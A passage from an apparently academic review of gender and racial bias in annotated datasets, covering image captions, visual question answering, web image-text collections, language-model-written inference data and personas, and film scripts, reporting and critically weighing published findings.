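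The Dutch and German captions show the same pattern. In both languages, workers called people white only to contrast them with someone of another ethnicity in the same photo. The English captions of these photos contained five exceptions. People describing a photo can still signal whiteness indirectly, for instance with "blonde".

Annotators differ in which group they treat as the default, depending on who they are. Van Miltenburg and colleagues mention that English-speaking workers called a woman with a camera in Flickr8k "Asian", while Chinese workers called her "middle-aged" in a Chinese version of the dataset. Japanese workers who described COCO photos often used words such as "foreign" until the researchers told them not to.

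Describers also mention ethnicity for more ordinary reasons. They notice that people in kilts or traditional dance costumes are displaying membership of a group. Workers who fear that a client will reject a vague caption may also mention skin color because they can find nothing else to say about a dull photo. That could explain why they mention race at all, but not why they mention it more often for some groups.

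### Who appears in the photos

Caption writers rarely call anyone white, so researchers can't use captions to count the white people in a dataset. For *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021), Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky instead paid Mechanical Turk workers to label 28,315 people in 15,762 COCO photos. Three workers judged each person's gender as male, female or unsure, and matched the skin to one of six tones on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. The researchers took the majority answer and grouped tones 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker.

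Labelers marked 47.4% of the people as male and 23.7% as female, and were unsure about most of the rest. Lighter-skinned people made up 61.0% and darker-skinned people 8.1%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. In 226 photos, or 1.4%, the main person was a darker-skinned woman. Skin tone is a rough stand-in for race. Although 77% of the labelers were white, labelers from different racial groups disagreed no more than labelers from the same group.

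The photos also contain associations that did not come from the people describing them. Sinks, potted plants and toothbrushes appear more than 13 times as often with lighter-skinned people as with darker-skinned people, well above the ratio expected from the number of people in each group.

In Visual Genome, a set of about 108,000 COCO photos from Flickr, 32.7% of the people whom workers labeled as a man, woman, boy or girl are female. The dataset's makers did not select by gender, so Harrison, Gualdoni and Boleda (2023), in *Run Like a Girl!*, attribute the shortage of women to what people uploaded to Flickr around the 2010s.

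ManyNames, a subset of Visual Genome, is 47.6% female. Limiting the number of photos per category to get more variety had the side effect of improving its gender balance. Yet only 30% of its photos of people playing sports show women or girls, while women make up about 44% of American college athletes.

### What describers mention

Zhao and colleagues estimate that COCO describers used a racial term for 0.54% of people who appear Black and 0.03% of people who appear white, or about 18 times as often for Black people. The estimate is based on training-set captions. The researchers had not labeled the photos in that set, so they assumed it had the same mix of people as the photos they had labeled. When describers called someone white, the caption also mentioned a person of another race 27% of the time.

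Captions may differ between groups because the photos differ. To control for this, Zhao and colleagues paired photos of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned people that looked alike once the people were masked out, and kept the closest 40% of pairs, 876 photos in all. A classifier given only the masked photos could not tell the two groups apart. Captions of the lighter-skinned group were slightly more positive, averaging 0.073 against 0.059 on a scale from -1 to 1. A classifier scored 69% at telling the groups apart by the meaning of the captions and 62% by their 100 most common words, where chance is 50%.

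These results are weaker evidence of describer bias than they seem. The 69% comes from captions that still contained racial terms, so marking may account for part of it. The 62% comes from captions without those terms, but the words that best indicated a darker-skinned person included "cat", "clock" and "tennis". Describers presumably used these words because the photos showed those things, which suggests that the paired photos still differed in content.

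People also refer to men and women differently when describing them doing the same thing. ManyNames has names from an average of 31 people for each photo. For people playing sports, Harrison and colleagues compared names such as "surfer" or "tennis player" with "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl". The sports names made up 46% of these names for men and boys and 35% for women and girls. The comparison does not control for the sport or for whether the person was in action, so some of the gap may come from differences between the photos.

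Bhargava's counts fit this result. Among COCO photos in which at least four of the five captions give the same gender and none gives the other, one caption used a neutral word in 39% of the photos of males and 31% of the photos of females. Describers may be using a neutral word such as "surfer" for a man where they would call a woman a "woman".

A stricter test keeps the photos as similar as possible. For *How Do We Talk About Other People?* (2019), Otterbacher, Barlas and colleagues used 597 portraits of Asian, Black, Latino and white adults. Everyone wore the same gray T-shirt and faced the camera with a neutral expression against a white background. Workers in India and the United States described each portrait with ten labels. About 40% of these descriptions mentioned race, ethnicity, nationality or religion, and about half included something abstract, such as a personality trait or an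 emotion.

The workers often mentioned different topics depending on the person's race and gender. The setting and clothes could not explain this, so it is the clearest evidence that describers add their own bias. The rates at which workers mentioned each topic probably do not apply to ordinary photos, where there is more to describe than a face.

### What captioning models pick up

Zhao and colleagues trained six captioning models on COCO and tested them on the labeled photos. Five never used racial terms. The sixth, Transformer, used racial or cultural terms for 14 photos, including 10 that no human describer had captioned with such terms. It captioned people watching a horse and carriage as "a group of indians", and a farmers' market as a street with a Mexican restaurant.

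On the paired photos, the models' captions differed less in meaning between the two groups than the human captions did (scores of 52% to 56%, against 69%). The models' vocabulary differed about as much or slightly more (63% to 68%, against 62%). The models mostly wrote bland sentences, which removed much of the difference in tone.

Four of the six models also matched the human captions better on photos of lighter-skinned people, by 2 to 3 points on a measure where they scored between 94 and 120. There was no noticeable gap on a measure of whether the caption names the right objects and relations. Zhao and colleagues conclude that bias is increasing in newer models, but the evidence is weak, since the gap on the first measure was 2.7 points for one of the older models and 3.0 for Oscar, the best of the newer ones.

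### Questions with no answer in the picture

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photo. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, examined five datasets that use COCO photos. They counted a question as about women if it contained words such as "girl" or "she" and no male words, and did the reverse for men. To find questions about race, they searched for "race" and "ethnicity" and excluded the answer "horse" because it usually meant a horse race.

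| Dataset | Who wrote the questions and answers | About men | About women | About race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Genome | Crowd workers | 111,286 | 56,013 | 619 |
| Visual7W | Crowd workers, with others checking | 10,641 | 5,030 | 74 |
| VQA 2.0 | One worker asked, ten others answered | 64,990 | 31,690 | 799 |
| GQA (a sample) | A program | 296,242 | 178,518 | 85 |
| OK-VQA | One worker asked, five others answered | 868 | 443 | 30 |

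Questions about men are about twice as common as questions about women, and the photos have a similar imbalance. GQA has 1.7 times as many questions about men as about women, even though a program wrote its questions from lists of the objects in each photo.

To find gendered answers, Hirota and colleagues used a score that corrects for this imbalance:

$$\mathrm{BS}(a) = \frac{c_m(a)}{c_m(a) + r\,c_w(a)}$$

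Here $c_m(a)$ and $c_w(a)$ are the numbers of times answer $a$ occurs for men and for women, and $r$ is the number of questions about men divided by the number about women. A score of 0.5 means the answer is equally common for both. In VQA 2.0, "skateboarding" occurs 835 times for men and 60 times for women, which gives a score of about 0.87. Other sports also lean strongly towards men, while "wine", "knife" and "cake" lean towards women.

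The skateboarding figure probably reflects the choice of photos more than the workers' beliefs, since most people who give that answer can see a skateboard. Guessing is easier to detect when the photo doesn't show the answer. When workers were asked what two women in a VQA 2.0 photo are talking about, their answers included "men", "hair" and "shopping". These guesses resemble the gossip in SNLI. In Visual Genome, the answer to why a woman is surfing is "to burn off calories", and the answer to why a man is crossing the road is "to go to work".

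Hirota and colleagues link such answers to how the datasets were made. In VQA 2.0 and OK-VQA, the person who asks a question does not have to supply an answer, so the datasets include unanswerable questions. Visual Genome did not filter out such questions either. The researchers found no stereotyped examples in GQA or in Visual7W, where other workers checked that an average person could answer each question. But they read just over 300 gendered examples per dataset. Even if these were a random sample, finding no stereotyped examples would be compatible with a rate of up to about 1%, or about 150 of Visual7W's questions about men or women.

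One difference from captions is that people name whiteness when asked about race. In VQA 2.0, "White" or "Caucasian" is 3.45 times as common an answer as "Black" or "African". The ratio of lighter-skinned to darker-skinned people in COCO is even higher, so workers may have been more likely to ask about race when the person was not white, though skin tones and racial terms are not directly comparable. Some answers were plainly guesses, such as "White" for a photo that shows only fingertips.

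Hirota and colleagues also report that about 65% of the nationality answers for Black people were American, which they see as a US-centered view. That figure includes the answer "African American", which many people use as a term for race rather than nationality.

### Image-text data from the web

Newer models learn from far larger collections of images and alt-text gathered from websites. Alt-text is the description a site attaches to an image, partly for visitors who cannot see it. Nobody wrote it for the dataset, so instructions to crowd workers did not influence it.

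*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the recent audits, used automatic classifiers to label about 200 million people in a collection of 400 million image-text pairs. About 42% appeared to be men and 35% women, a smaller gap than in COCO. About 28% appeared white, four times as many as appeared Black, the next largest group, but the classifier could not assign a race to more than half. Its racial labels agreed with those of human checkers almost as well as the checkers agreed with each other.

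Girrbach and colleagues then looked at images whose alt-text contained any of 63 words related to crime. Compared with their share of the whole collection, men appeared 57% more often in these images, Black people 51% more often and Middle Eastern people about three times as often, while white people appeared 22% less often. These figures do not show whether the people who wrote the alt-text stereotyped anyone, because accurate alt-text would produce the same association if news sites published many photos of Middle Eastern people in reports on crime.

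In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) found a similar skew in 79,902 faces from a larger collection. White people made up 50% to 60% of the faces. One classifier put the share of men at 57% to 61% and another at over 70%, so such labels are uncertain. Men were overrepresented among angry faces and women among happy ones. However, the emotion classifier is right only 66% of the time on its own test set, and it could create part of this association if it tends to label men's faces as angry.

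The skew towards men and white people therefore persists in much larger datasets. Neither audit covers video or tests what describers choose to mention.

Models trained on image-text data also mark race unevenly. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that models often used "Black" or "African-American" in text about images of Black people, but did not use "white" or "Caucasian" for white people. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) examined CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For about half of the white faces in two datasets and a third in another, CLIP scored "a photo of a person" higher than "a photo of a white person". For Black and Asian faces, it tended to give the higher score to the text that named the race.

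## What changes with the instructions and with language models as writers

SNLI's workers and caption writers both wrote stereotypes, though only the caption writers could see the people they were describing. The cause could be the task, the instructions and their examples, or the particular writers. To tell these apart, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same. Some have done this to study the wording of datasets, and Proebsting and Poliak did it to study stereotypes by giving SNLI's task to language models.

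### Patterns copied from the examples

Instructions for paid writers usually include a few examples, which the writers tend to imitate. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 benchmarks, most of them question-answering datasets, with what workers wrote. The most common wording in each benchmark's examples appeared, on average, in 73% of the examples and 61% of the collected items. In Quoref, which tests whether a model can tell whom or what a text refers to, some version of "What is the name" appeared in 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions.

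This comparison can't show that the examples caused the pattern, because some tasks have an obvious phrasing. Many people would start a question about an event's length with "how long" whatever the instructions contained. Parmar and colleagues therefore had graduate students write questions from the same instructions, with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. Quoref's pattern appeared in 32% of questions written with examples and 8% of those written without. These are rough estimates because there were only ten participants, but they suggest that both the task and the examples contribute to the pattern.

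Parmar and colleagues measured wording, not demographic bias, but their results still help interpret SNLI. SNLI's example about two dogs mentions no men or women, so workers cannot have taken "gossip" and "husbands" from it. The example's purpose clause may have encouraged workers to add a motive, which they had to think of themselves. If so, a different example would change how often workers guess at motives, but not necessarily what they guess about women.

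### A few prolific writers

Individual writers also leave recognizable patterns. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets that record who wrote each example. One person wrote 24% of OpenBookQA, a set of about 5,500 science questions by 84 people. A classifier that saw only the text was good at recognizing this writer and the five most productive writers of CommonsenseQA, which has about 11,000 questions by 132 people. It did poorly on MultiNLI, where 380 people wrote about 400,000 pairs.

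Geva and colleagues then tested models on examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. In five such tests on OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random test sets of the same size. To check whether those writers had just written harder questions, the researchers took the most productive writers and moved 10% to 30% of each one's examples from the test set into the training set. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on both question-answering datasets, so the model's unfamiliarity with a writer's style had lowered accuracy, in addition to any effect of difficult questions. On MultiNLI the same change made almost no difference.

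This study does not measure demographic bias either. But MultiNLI largely followed SNLI's procedure, and SNLI had even more writers, about 2,500. A few prolific writers are therefore unlikely to explain the broad contrast between women and men in SNLI, though one person could account for a rare word such as "sking". A dataset written by a language model, by contrast, has only one writer.

### SNLI's instructions given to language models

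Proebsting and Poliak replaced SNLI's workers with language models. They gave a third of SNLI's training captions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b, with the original instructions changed only slightly to get output in a fixed format. Each model produced about 134,000 training pairs. They checked 300 pairs from each model by hand and agreed with the label for 94% of GPT-4's, 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's, compared with 93% for SNLI. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

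For the caption "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", the SNLI worker's false sentence put the women in a living room. GPT-4's had them swimming in a pool, and Mistral's had them shopping for clothes. For the same caption and label, a model's sentence and the worker's shared only about a fifth of their combined vocabulary, so the models were not copying SNLI word for word.

The label was easier to predict from the models' sentences than from the workers'. Proebsting and Poliak trained BERT, a smaller language model, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 96% on GPT-4's data, 91% on Llama's and 86% on Mistral's, compared with 72% on SNLI. Repetition explains much of this difference. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its false sentences, over a fifth of the total. A simpler classifier that could use only ten words scored above 60% on every model's data but barely beat the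 baseline on SNLI. SNLI's workers had been told not to reuse sentences, but the models handled each caption separately and could not follow such a rule.

The models also seem to have copied words from the examples, as people do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak point out that "catch" indicates a neutral sentence in Llama's data, and "sitting" and "couch" indicate a false one in Mistral's. All three words are in SNLI's example about the dogs. "Couch" is a clue in the human data too, where 81% of its 477 uses are in false sentences.

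### Similar stereotypes about women and men

To look for stereotypes, Proebsting and Poliak used PMI to find the words most associated with "woman", "women", "man" and "men" in the same hypothesis, leaving out words that were already in the caption. The table omits pronouns and shows only the words from each top-ten list that pass the significance test.

| Writer | With "woman" or "women" | With "man" or "men" |
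|---|---|---|
| SNLI workers | mascara, knits, applies, makeup, knitting, cakes, talking | compete, suits |
| GPT-4 | bikini, oven, dress, ballroom, cookies, baking, heels, dresses, mall, yoga, shopping, relaxing, picnic, sunbathing, dancing | shaving, suit, mowing, beard, tie, frowning, suits, football, basketball, gym, skyscraper |
| Llama-2 70b | lap, makeup, applying, arms, nails, mirror, knitting, sunbathing, flower, tea, clothing | shaving, basketball, beard, guitar, golf, stadium, walks, football, field, games, video, playing |
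| Mistral 7b | cradling, baby, flower, Japanese, traditional | diving, swinging, boxing, suits, sparring, fighting, basketball |

People and models associated women with appearance and domestic or leisure activities, and men with work clothes and physical activity. The models added some stereotypes not in the workers' lists, such as GPT-4's "oven" and "cookies". A few words, such as "beard", reflect physical differences and are not stereotypes.

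More words pass the test for GPT-4 than for the workers, but this does not mean that GPT-4's stereotypes are stronger. A writer who repeats the same scenes produces larger word counts, which reach significance more easily.

Some results contradict the stereotypes. When Proebsting and Poliak compared words in the caption with words in the hypothesis, "scientist" was among the top words for "woman" in the true sentences written by Llama and Mistral, and "businesswoman" was among them in GPT-4's neutral sentences. "Athletes" was in one of Mistral's lists for "women". None of these words passes the significance test. "Scientist" may also be weak evidence of the models' assumptions, since a true sentence has to follow from the caption, and the caption may have described a woman in a laboratory.

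The false sentences contain a less obvious stereotype. When the caption mentioned women, the top words in GPT-4's false sentences included "men", "suits", "meeting" and "business". When it mentioned a man, they included "bikini". GPT-4 apparently often changed the clothes and the activity to match the swapped gender.

The results for race are unclear. For most racial and ethnic terms, the top words were uninformative ones such as "is" and "a". "Sushi" was in GPT-4's list for "Asian" in neutral sentences but did not pass the test. Proebsting and Poliak suggest that the models mentioned race too seldom for associations to emerge. They counted phrases such as "Asian woman" and found far fewer in the models' hypotheses than in SNLI's. This can't be the whole explanation, because the SNLI workers did mention race, and their top words in the same analysis were also mostly uninformative. A third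 of the corpus may be too little data for this analysis.

### The task, shared culture or training data

Three models from different companies produced much the same contrast between women and men as the workers did, so a few prejudiced workers cannot be the main cause of it. Asking for a plausible detail about a stranger may lead almost any writer to stereotypes. Another possibility is that the writers share a culture in which these associations are common.

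The models are not independent evidence for either, however, because they learned from text that people wrote. Their training data may have included SNLI. Proebsting and Poliak wanted to check this with models whose training data is public, but those models could not reliably write true sentences. The low overlap with SNLI makes direct copying unlikely, but a model can learn to associate women with baking without memorizing any sentence about it.

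Proebsting and Poliak also used only one prompt. They changed the writer but kept SNLI's instructions, so their results cannot separate the effect of the task from the effect of how the instructions describe it. Separating them would require giving the same model several versions of the instructions, with different examples or a request to avoid guessing about people.

*The Impostor is Among Us* (2025) compared human-written and AI-written personas, which are short profiles of invented users. Ten specialists in human-computer interaction, none with much experience writing personas, each wrote one, and AI wrote another ten. Survey participants found the AI-written personas clearer and more consistent, but also more stereotypical. With only ten texts of each kind, this is weak evidence that models stereotype more than people do.

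### Newer models as writers

GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral 7b all date from 2023. Most studies of later models ask for personas instead of sentence pairs, which makes it easier to count who appears. The largest is *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which covers over 1.5 million profiles written by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. The researchers asked the models for a profile of someone in each of 41 occupations "in the United States", with fields for gender and ethnicity, and compared the results with official labor statistics.

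Each model usually gave most profiles in an occupation the same gender. In the typical occupation, the share was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. This was usually the majority gender among real workers, so the profiles exaggerated existing majorities. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the profiles reversed the real majority, usually in favor of women. Women are 23% of American chefs but a majority of the chefs in all four models' profiles. In Gemini's profiles, 78% of engineers were women, compared with 15% in reality. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that developers overcorrected when trying to increase diversity.

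The racial skews are larger. Averaged over occupations and models, white people's share was 31 percentage points too low, Black people's 9 points too low, Hispanic people's 17 points too high, and Asian people's 12 points too high. Because Black people's real share is much smaller than white people's, the 9-point shortfall removes most Black workers from many occupations. In GPT-4's profiles, Black workers appeared mainly in a few jobs such as security guard and bus driver. Gemini's profiles otherwise had the most varied racial mix, but 99.9% of their housekeepers were Hispanic.

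GPT-4, a writer in both studies, seldom mentioned race when SNLI's instructions left the choice open, but it produced strongly skewed profiles when a form required an ethnicity. The instructions thus affect whether a racial bias is visible at all, which changes how the unclear racial findings for NLI should be read.

The instructions may also affect the direction of the bias. *The Personality Trap* (2026) reports that five language models, asked to invent people from answers to personality questionnaires, overrepresented young, educated, white and Western people. In the occupational profiles, by contrast, white people were underrepresented. The studies used different models and points of comparison, so they don't isolate the effect of the instructions, but a model evidently doesn't have one racial skew that carries over to every dataset. In the same study, several models overrepresented non-binary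 and LGBTQ+ people when the researchers raised the score for psychoticism, a trait associated with hostility and impulsiveness.

Naming a group in the prompt controls how often the group appears in the data, but the model may still describe some groups differently from others. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had models write self-descriptions for people of specified gender and ethnicity. The descriptions for non-binary people were the least varied and contained the most words that set the group apart, while the descriptions for men were among the most varied. Up to 10.5% of the texts for Hispanic people were not in English, compared with at most 0.8% for any other racial group.

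Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025), in *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, fed a model's text back to it as a prompt over three generations. Gender bias grew by 36% when it started low and shrank by 26% when it started high, moving toward the model's own level of bias in both cases. If this holds more generally, the choice of model matters more in the long run than how balanced the starting text is.

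In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) retrained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on professional biographies it had written itself, and measured how much better it recognized the occupations of one gender than those of the other. When the model continued the openings of real biographies, this gap rose from 13.2 to 15.8 after one round and 19.4 after five. The first round barely changed the model's score on a general-knowledge test, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the early increase in bias. When the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and then fell back to 13.5, while the model became less accurate at recognizing occupations.

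New datasets still come out without such checks. *Synthetic Data Generation for Training Diversified Commonsense Reasoning Models* (2026) presents CommonSyn, a model-written dataset for everyday reasoning. The paper measures quality and diversity but leaves social bias to future work, and it advises users to test for bias before deployment.

### Whether mentioning race less is a gain

Fewer mentions of race can be an improvement. Some SNLI workers swapped one race for another to contradict a caption, and caption writers named race much more often for Black people than for white people. A model that leaves out race when it is irrelevant to the sentence avoids both problems.

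Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, define a harmful omission, or erasure, as a text giving something less emphasis than a better alternative would. "Better" here means contributing less to an unjust social pattern. Under this definition, anyone who alleges erasure has to say what is missing, what information the text should reflect, which unjust pattern the omission continues and what the alternative would look like.

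Suppose a caption describes an Asian woman cooking, and a model writes "A person is preparing food" as the sentence that must be true. The sentence omits the woman's race and gender, but SNLI's instructions require only a true statement, and it is hard to name a clearly better alternative. The case would be different if a model regularly kept "white" and dropped "Asian". A total count of racial terms would not show that pattern.

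The near-absence of Black workers from occupational profiles fits the definition much better. The profiles are supposed to represent American workers, and an obvious alternative would be to include Black people across occupations. How often they should appear is harder to settle. Liu and colleagues criticize an earlier study for assuming without explanation that a model's output should match population figures, and van der Linden and colleagues treat the labor statistics as a description of the workforce, not as an ideal.

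A text can also convey race without naming it. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) examined 500,000 short texts that five models from 2023 wrote in response to prompts that specified no race, gender or sexual orientation. The researchers estimated characters' race from their first names, using the races that Florida voters with those names had reported, and found that the models left out minority groups or cast them in subordinate roles. Counting phrases such as "Asian woman" would miss this, but that limitation matters less for SNLI-style sentences, which rarely name anyone.

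Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that avoiding race can make a model more biased. They compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with extra training to make it helpful and harmless. When asked directly, that version agreed with only 8% of statements linking "black" to weapons, guilt or negative traits, compared with 50% for the other version. But when it had to match "black" and "white" with such words, it matched the negative ones with "black" 91% of the time, compared with 64% for the other version. Tests on a smaller Llama 3 model suggested that the extra training made it treat the two words as colors rather than races, and Sun and colleagues think this keeps its safeguards from working.

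The model may also have taken "black" as a color, in which case matching it with "revolver" may have nothing to do with people. When the researchers used names that indicate race more clearly, such as DeShawn and Jake, the biased answers fell to 39%, below the 50% expected by chance. The study is good evidence that a model can have racial associations even when it doesn't mention race, but weaker evidence that not mentioning race creates them.

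## How films portray gender and race

Zellers and colleagues expected SWAG to keep the bias of movies. Researchers have measured that bias mostly through scripts, which are easy to find online and easy for software to process. Large studies of finished films came later, partly for legal reasons.

### Who appears and who talks to whom

For *Gender-Distinguishing Features in Film Dialogue* (2016), Schofield and Mehr used the Cornell Movie-Dialogs Corpus, which contains dialogue from 617 film scripts. The corpus already had gender labels for 3,015 characters. They labeled another 1,358 by looking up first names in lists of the 1,000 most common names for American boys and girls, excluding names that appeared on both. Of all the labeled characters, 33.1% were female. This share stayed about the same from decade to decade, although Schofield and Mehr had expected it to rise.

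They also counted the pairs of characters who have at least one conversation. Of the 4,676 pairs, 374 consisted of two women, compared with about 509 expected if gender made no difference to who talks to whom. There were 2,225 pairs of men, compared with an expected 2,099, and the number of mixed pairs was close to the expected number. The expected numbers are approximate because the calculation pools all the films, although characters can only meet others in their own film.

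Female characters talk to fewer people, which explains much of the shortfall. Women fill 30.2% of the places in these pairs, less than their share of the characters. At that percentage, chance would produce about 427 pairs of women, so having fewer conversation partners accounts for roughly 80 of the 135 missing pairs. The rest are missing because women talk to men more often than chance predicts.

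Women's share of characters also varies by genre, at 20% in war films, 29% in action films and 40% in horror films. A higher share does not always mean a better portrayal. In *Linguistic analysis of differences in portrayal of movie characters* (2017), Ramakrishna, Martínez and colleagues found that horror was the only genre in which women talked to significantly more characters than men. They connect this with earlier research showing that women are prominent in horror films particularly as victims of violence. Adding horror films to a dataset could therefore reduce its representation skew but also introduce a stereotyped association between women and victimhood.

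### Gender and race inferred from names

In July 2020, Schofield and Mehr added a note to their paper advising against inferring gender from names. When they checked 100 of their new labels by hand, 94 were correct. They now regret accepting the 6% error rate, because each error misgenders someone. The method is also less accurate for non-Western and gender-neutral names. Even a method that classified every man and woman correctly would leave out non-binary characters.

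They considered two replacements and rejected both. Looking up the actor's gender fails when an actor plays a character of another gender, and pronouns in plot summaries may reflect that a writer or another character is hostile towards a trans character. They decided to leave the paper available with an apology instead of retracting it.

The note has little effect on the 33.1% figure as a rough total. An error rate of 6% would mean about 80 wrong labels among 4,373 characters, and the share of women was 32.0% before Schofield and Mehr added any names. The note matters more for questions about particular groups. A woman whose name is uncommon in the United States may be missing from the data, so the method is poorly suited to studying how films portray immigrant women, for example. Several other studies in this section also infer gender from names.

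Inferring race from names is even riskier. In *On-Screen Inertia*, Ibrahim, Rahwan and colleagues (2026) used software to guess race and gender from the names in the credits of 76,815 American films released between 1900 and 2024. By this method, white actors had 88% of the cast roles in the 2020s. A count by the University of Southern California's Annenberg Inclusion Initiative, which *Race- and gender-based under-representation of creative contributors* summarizes, found a much lower white share, 66% of speaking characters in the 100 top-grossing films of 2019.

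The two counts cover different films, and credits include people who never speak. But many Black Americans have names that are just as common among white Americans, and software may well label them white. Ibrahim and colleagues also discarded names that the software classified with low confidence, which they acknowledge probably removed minority actors more often than white ones. They conclude that their estimates of minority underrepresentation are conservative, but this seems backwards, since removing minority actors makes them look more underrepresented than they are. Their comparisons between decades are more reliable than the percentages, provided the software's errors did not change much over time.

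### What men and women say

Schofield and Mehr tested whether male and female characters speak differently. They chose equal numbers of men and women from each film so that military vocabulary, for example, would not seem male just because war films have mostly male characters. They used only characters with at least three conversations, ten utterances and 100 words, which left 552 of each gender. A classifier based on the words and short phrases each character used identified the character's gender correctly 73.6% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They tested it on films excluded from its training data, so it could not succeed by recognizing one screenwriter's style.

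Male characters swore more, while female characters used more greetings and more words like "please", "so" and "really". Men also said "she" and "her" more often, and women said "he" and "him" more often. To exclude differences that could arise by chance, Schofield and Mehr randomly reassigned the lines between the genders 20 times and reported only words with a larger difference than any in those trials.

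The same pronouns stood out in comparisons of whole conversations. Two men talking to each other were especially likely to say "her" and "she", and two women to say "he" and "him". Conversations between a man and a woman more often contained "feel" and "you love". These differences become clear only over many lines, however. A classifier that had to decide from a single conversation whether the speakers were two men, two women or a man and a woman was right only 38% of the time, where chance is 33%.

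SNLI's workers associated women with husbands, and film dialogue contains a similar link, but in both directions. Some of the other differences match research on real speech, so screenwriters may not have invented them, but a model trained on the dialogue would learn them either way.

Ramakrishna and colleagues used word lists to score the dialogue in 945 scripts. Female characters used more positive language, fewer words about achievement and death, and less profanity than male characters. These differences are statistically reliable but often small. Median positivity, for example, was 0.242 for women and 0.228 for men on a scale from -1 to 1. Women have 29% of the roles and 29% of the utterances, so female characters speak about as often as male characters on average, and the imbalance in dialogue comes from the number of roles.

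### Power and agency in verbs

Two characters can appear equally often while one of them makes all the decisions. To measure such differences in power and agency, Sap, Prasetio and colleagues (2017), in *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films*, labeled verbs by what they imply about the person who does the action. In one of their examples, "He implored the tribunal to show mercy", the verb implies that the man has less power than the tribunal. Replacing "implored" with "demanded" would imply that he had authority over the tribunal, even though he wants the same thing.

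Power is a relation between two parties, whereas agency is the degree to which the person who acts is decisive and moves the story forward. In "The princess waited for her prince", the verb "waited" gives the princess low agency.

Sap and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of about 1,700 verbs for power and 2,000 for agency. The workers saw placeholders, as in "X rescued Y", so that a character's gender could not influence them. The researchers then applied the labels to 772 scripts with about 21,000 characters, of whom 34.6% were women. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of a character being female change with the kinds of verbs in the script. They coded men as 0 and women as 1, so a negative number means that the verbs are more typical of male characters.

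| Kind of verb | Narration about the character | The character's own dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| High agency | −0.951 | −2.177 |
| Low agency | 0.277 | 0.968 |
| Power over the other party | −0.468 | −0.542 |
| Less power than the other party | Not significant | 0.236 |

The coefficients are changes in the logarithm of the odds for an increase of one standard deviation. For high-agency verbs in narration, the odds of the character being female are multiplied by:

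$$e^{-0.951} \approx 0.39$$

If a character would otherwise have a 34.6% chance of being female, one standard deviation more of such verbs lowers it to about 17%. The results held when Sap and colleagues controlled for genre, so they do not just reflect the number of men in action films.

The narration results are better evidence of how films portray women than the dialogue results, because in narration the character performs the action. The dialogue measure counts the verbs a character says, whoever does the action, so a woman who talks about her brother's victories scores high on agency. However, Sap and colleagues found other signs of lower status in women's dialogue. Women used more hedges, such as "maybe", while men gave more orders.

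The workers often disagreed about the verbs. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Two workers chose the same label only 56% of the time for power and 51% for agency. But most disagreements were between a neutral label and one of the others. If neutral is counted as agreeing with either side, agreement rises to 96% for power and 94% for agency. Alpha also tends to be low when most items belong to one category, and here 73% of the verbs gave power to the person acting and 78% implied high agency.

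The workers did not see the characters' gender, so random mistakes in their labels would mostly make the difference between men and women harder to detect. A systematic error would be more serious. Workers may regard some verbs as passive because they associate those verbs with women, even when the character's name is hidden. The labels also ignore context, so a sniper who waits for a target counts as having low agency.

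Of the kinds of film text measured, script narration is the closest to the audio descriptions in SWAG, since both describe visible actions. The answer to a SWAG question usually includes the verb, so if describers' verbs differ by the character's gender as screenwriters' verbs do, the correct answers will contain that difference.

### The Bechdel test

A film passes the Bechdel test if it has two named women who talk to each other about something other than a man. The test comes from a comic by Alison Bechdel. Sap and colleagues found ratings for 324 of the films in their collection, and 42% of those failed.

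This failure rate is unsurprising given Schofield and Mehr's counts. They recorded 374 pairs of women in 617 scripts, so at least 243 scripts (39%) have no recorded conversation between women. Some of those films may include a conversation that Schofield and Mehr missed, since their data has few labels for minor female roles.

The Bechdel test is easy to apply, but it does not show what the women do. Sap and colleagues compared power and agency in *Frozen* and *Cinderella*, which both pass. In plot summaries from Wikipedia, Elsa in *Frozen* has high power and agency, while Anna and Cinderella have much less, even though they are also main characters. A film can also fail the test because its one powerful woman works among men.

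Across the 324 films, more female dialogue was associated with passing the test, as expected, but more frequent use of high-agency verbs in women's dialogue was associated with failing it. Sap and colleagues suggest that such films may show women mainly in male-dominated settings. This result needs some caution because the coefficients for the amount of dialogue and for high agency are large, nearly equal and opposite in sign (10.02 and -9.65). This can happen when two measures rise and fall together, in which case the model may not separate their effects reliably.

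Neither kind of measure can replace the other. A dataset built only from films that pass the Bechdel test would have more women talking to each other, but those women could still be portrayed as passive characters who wait for men to act.

### Race in casts and scripts

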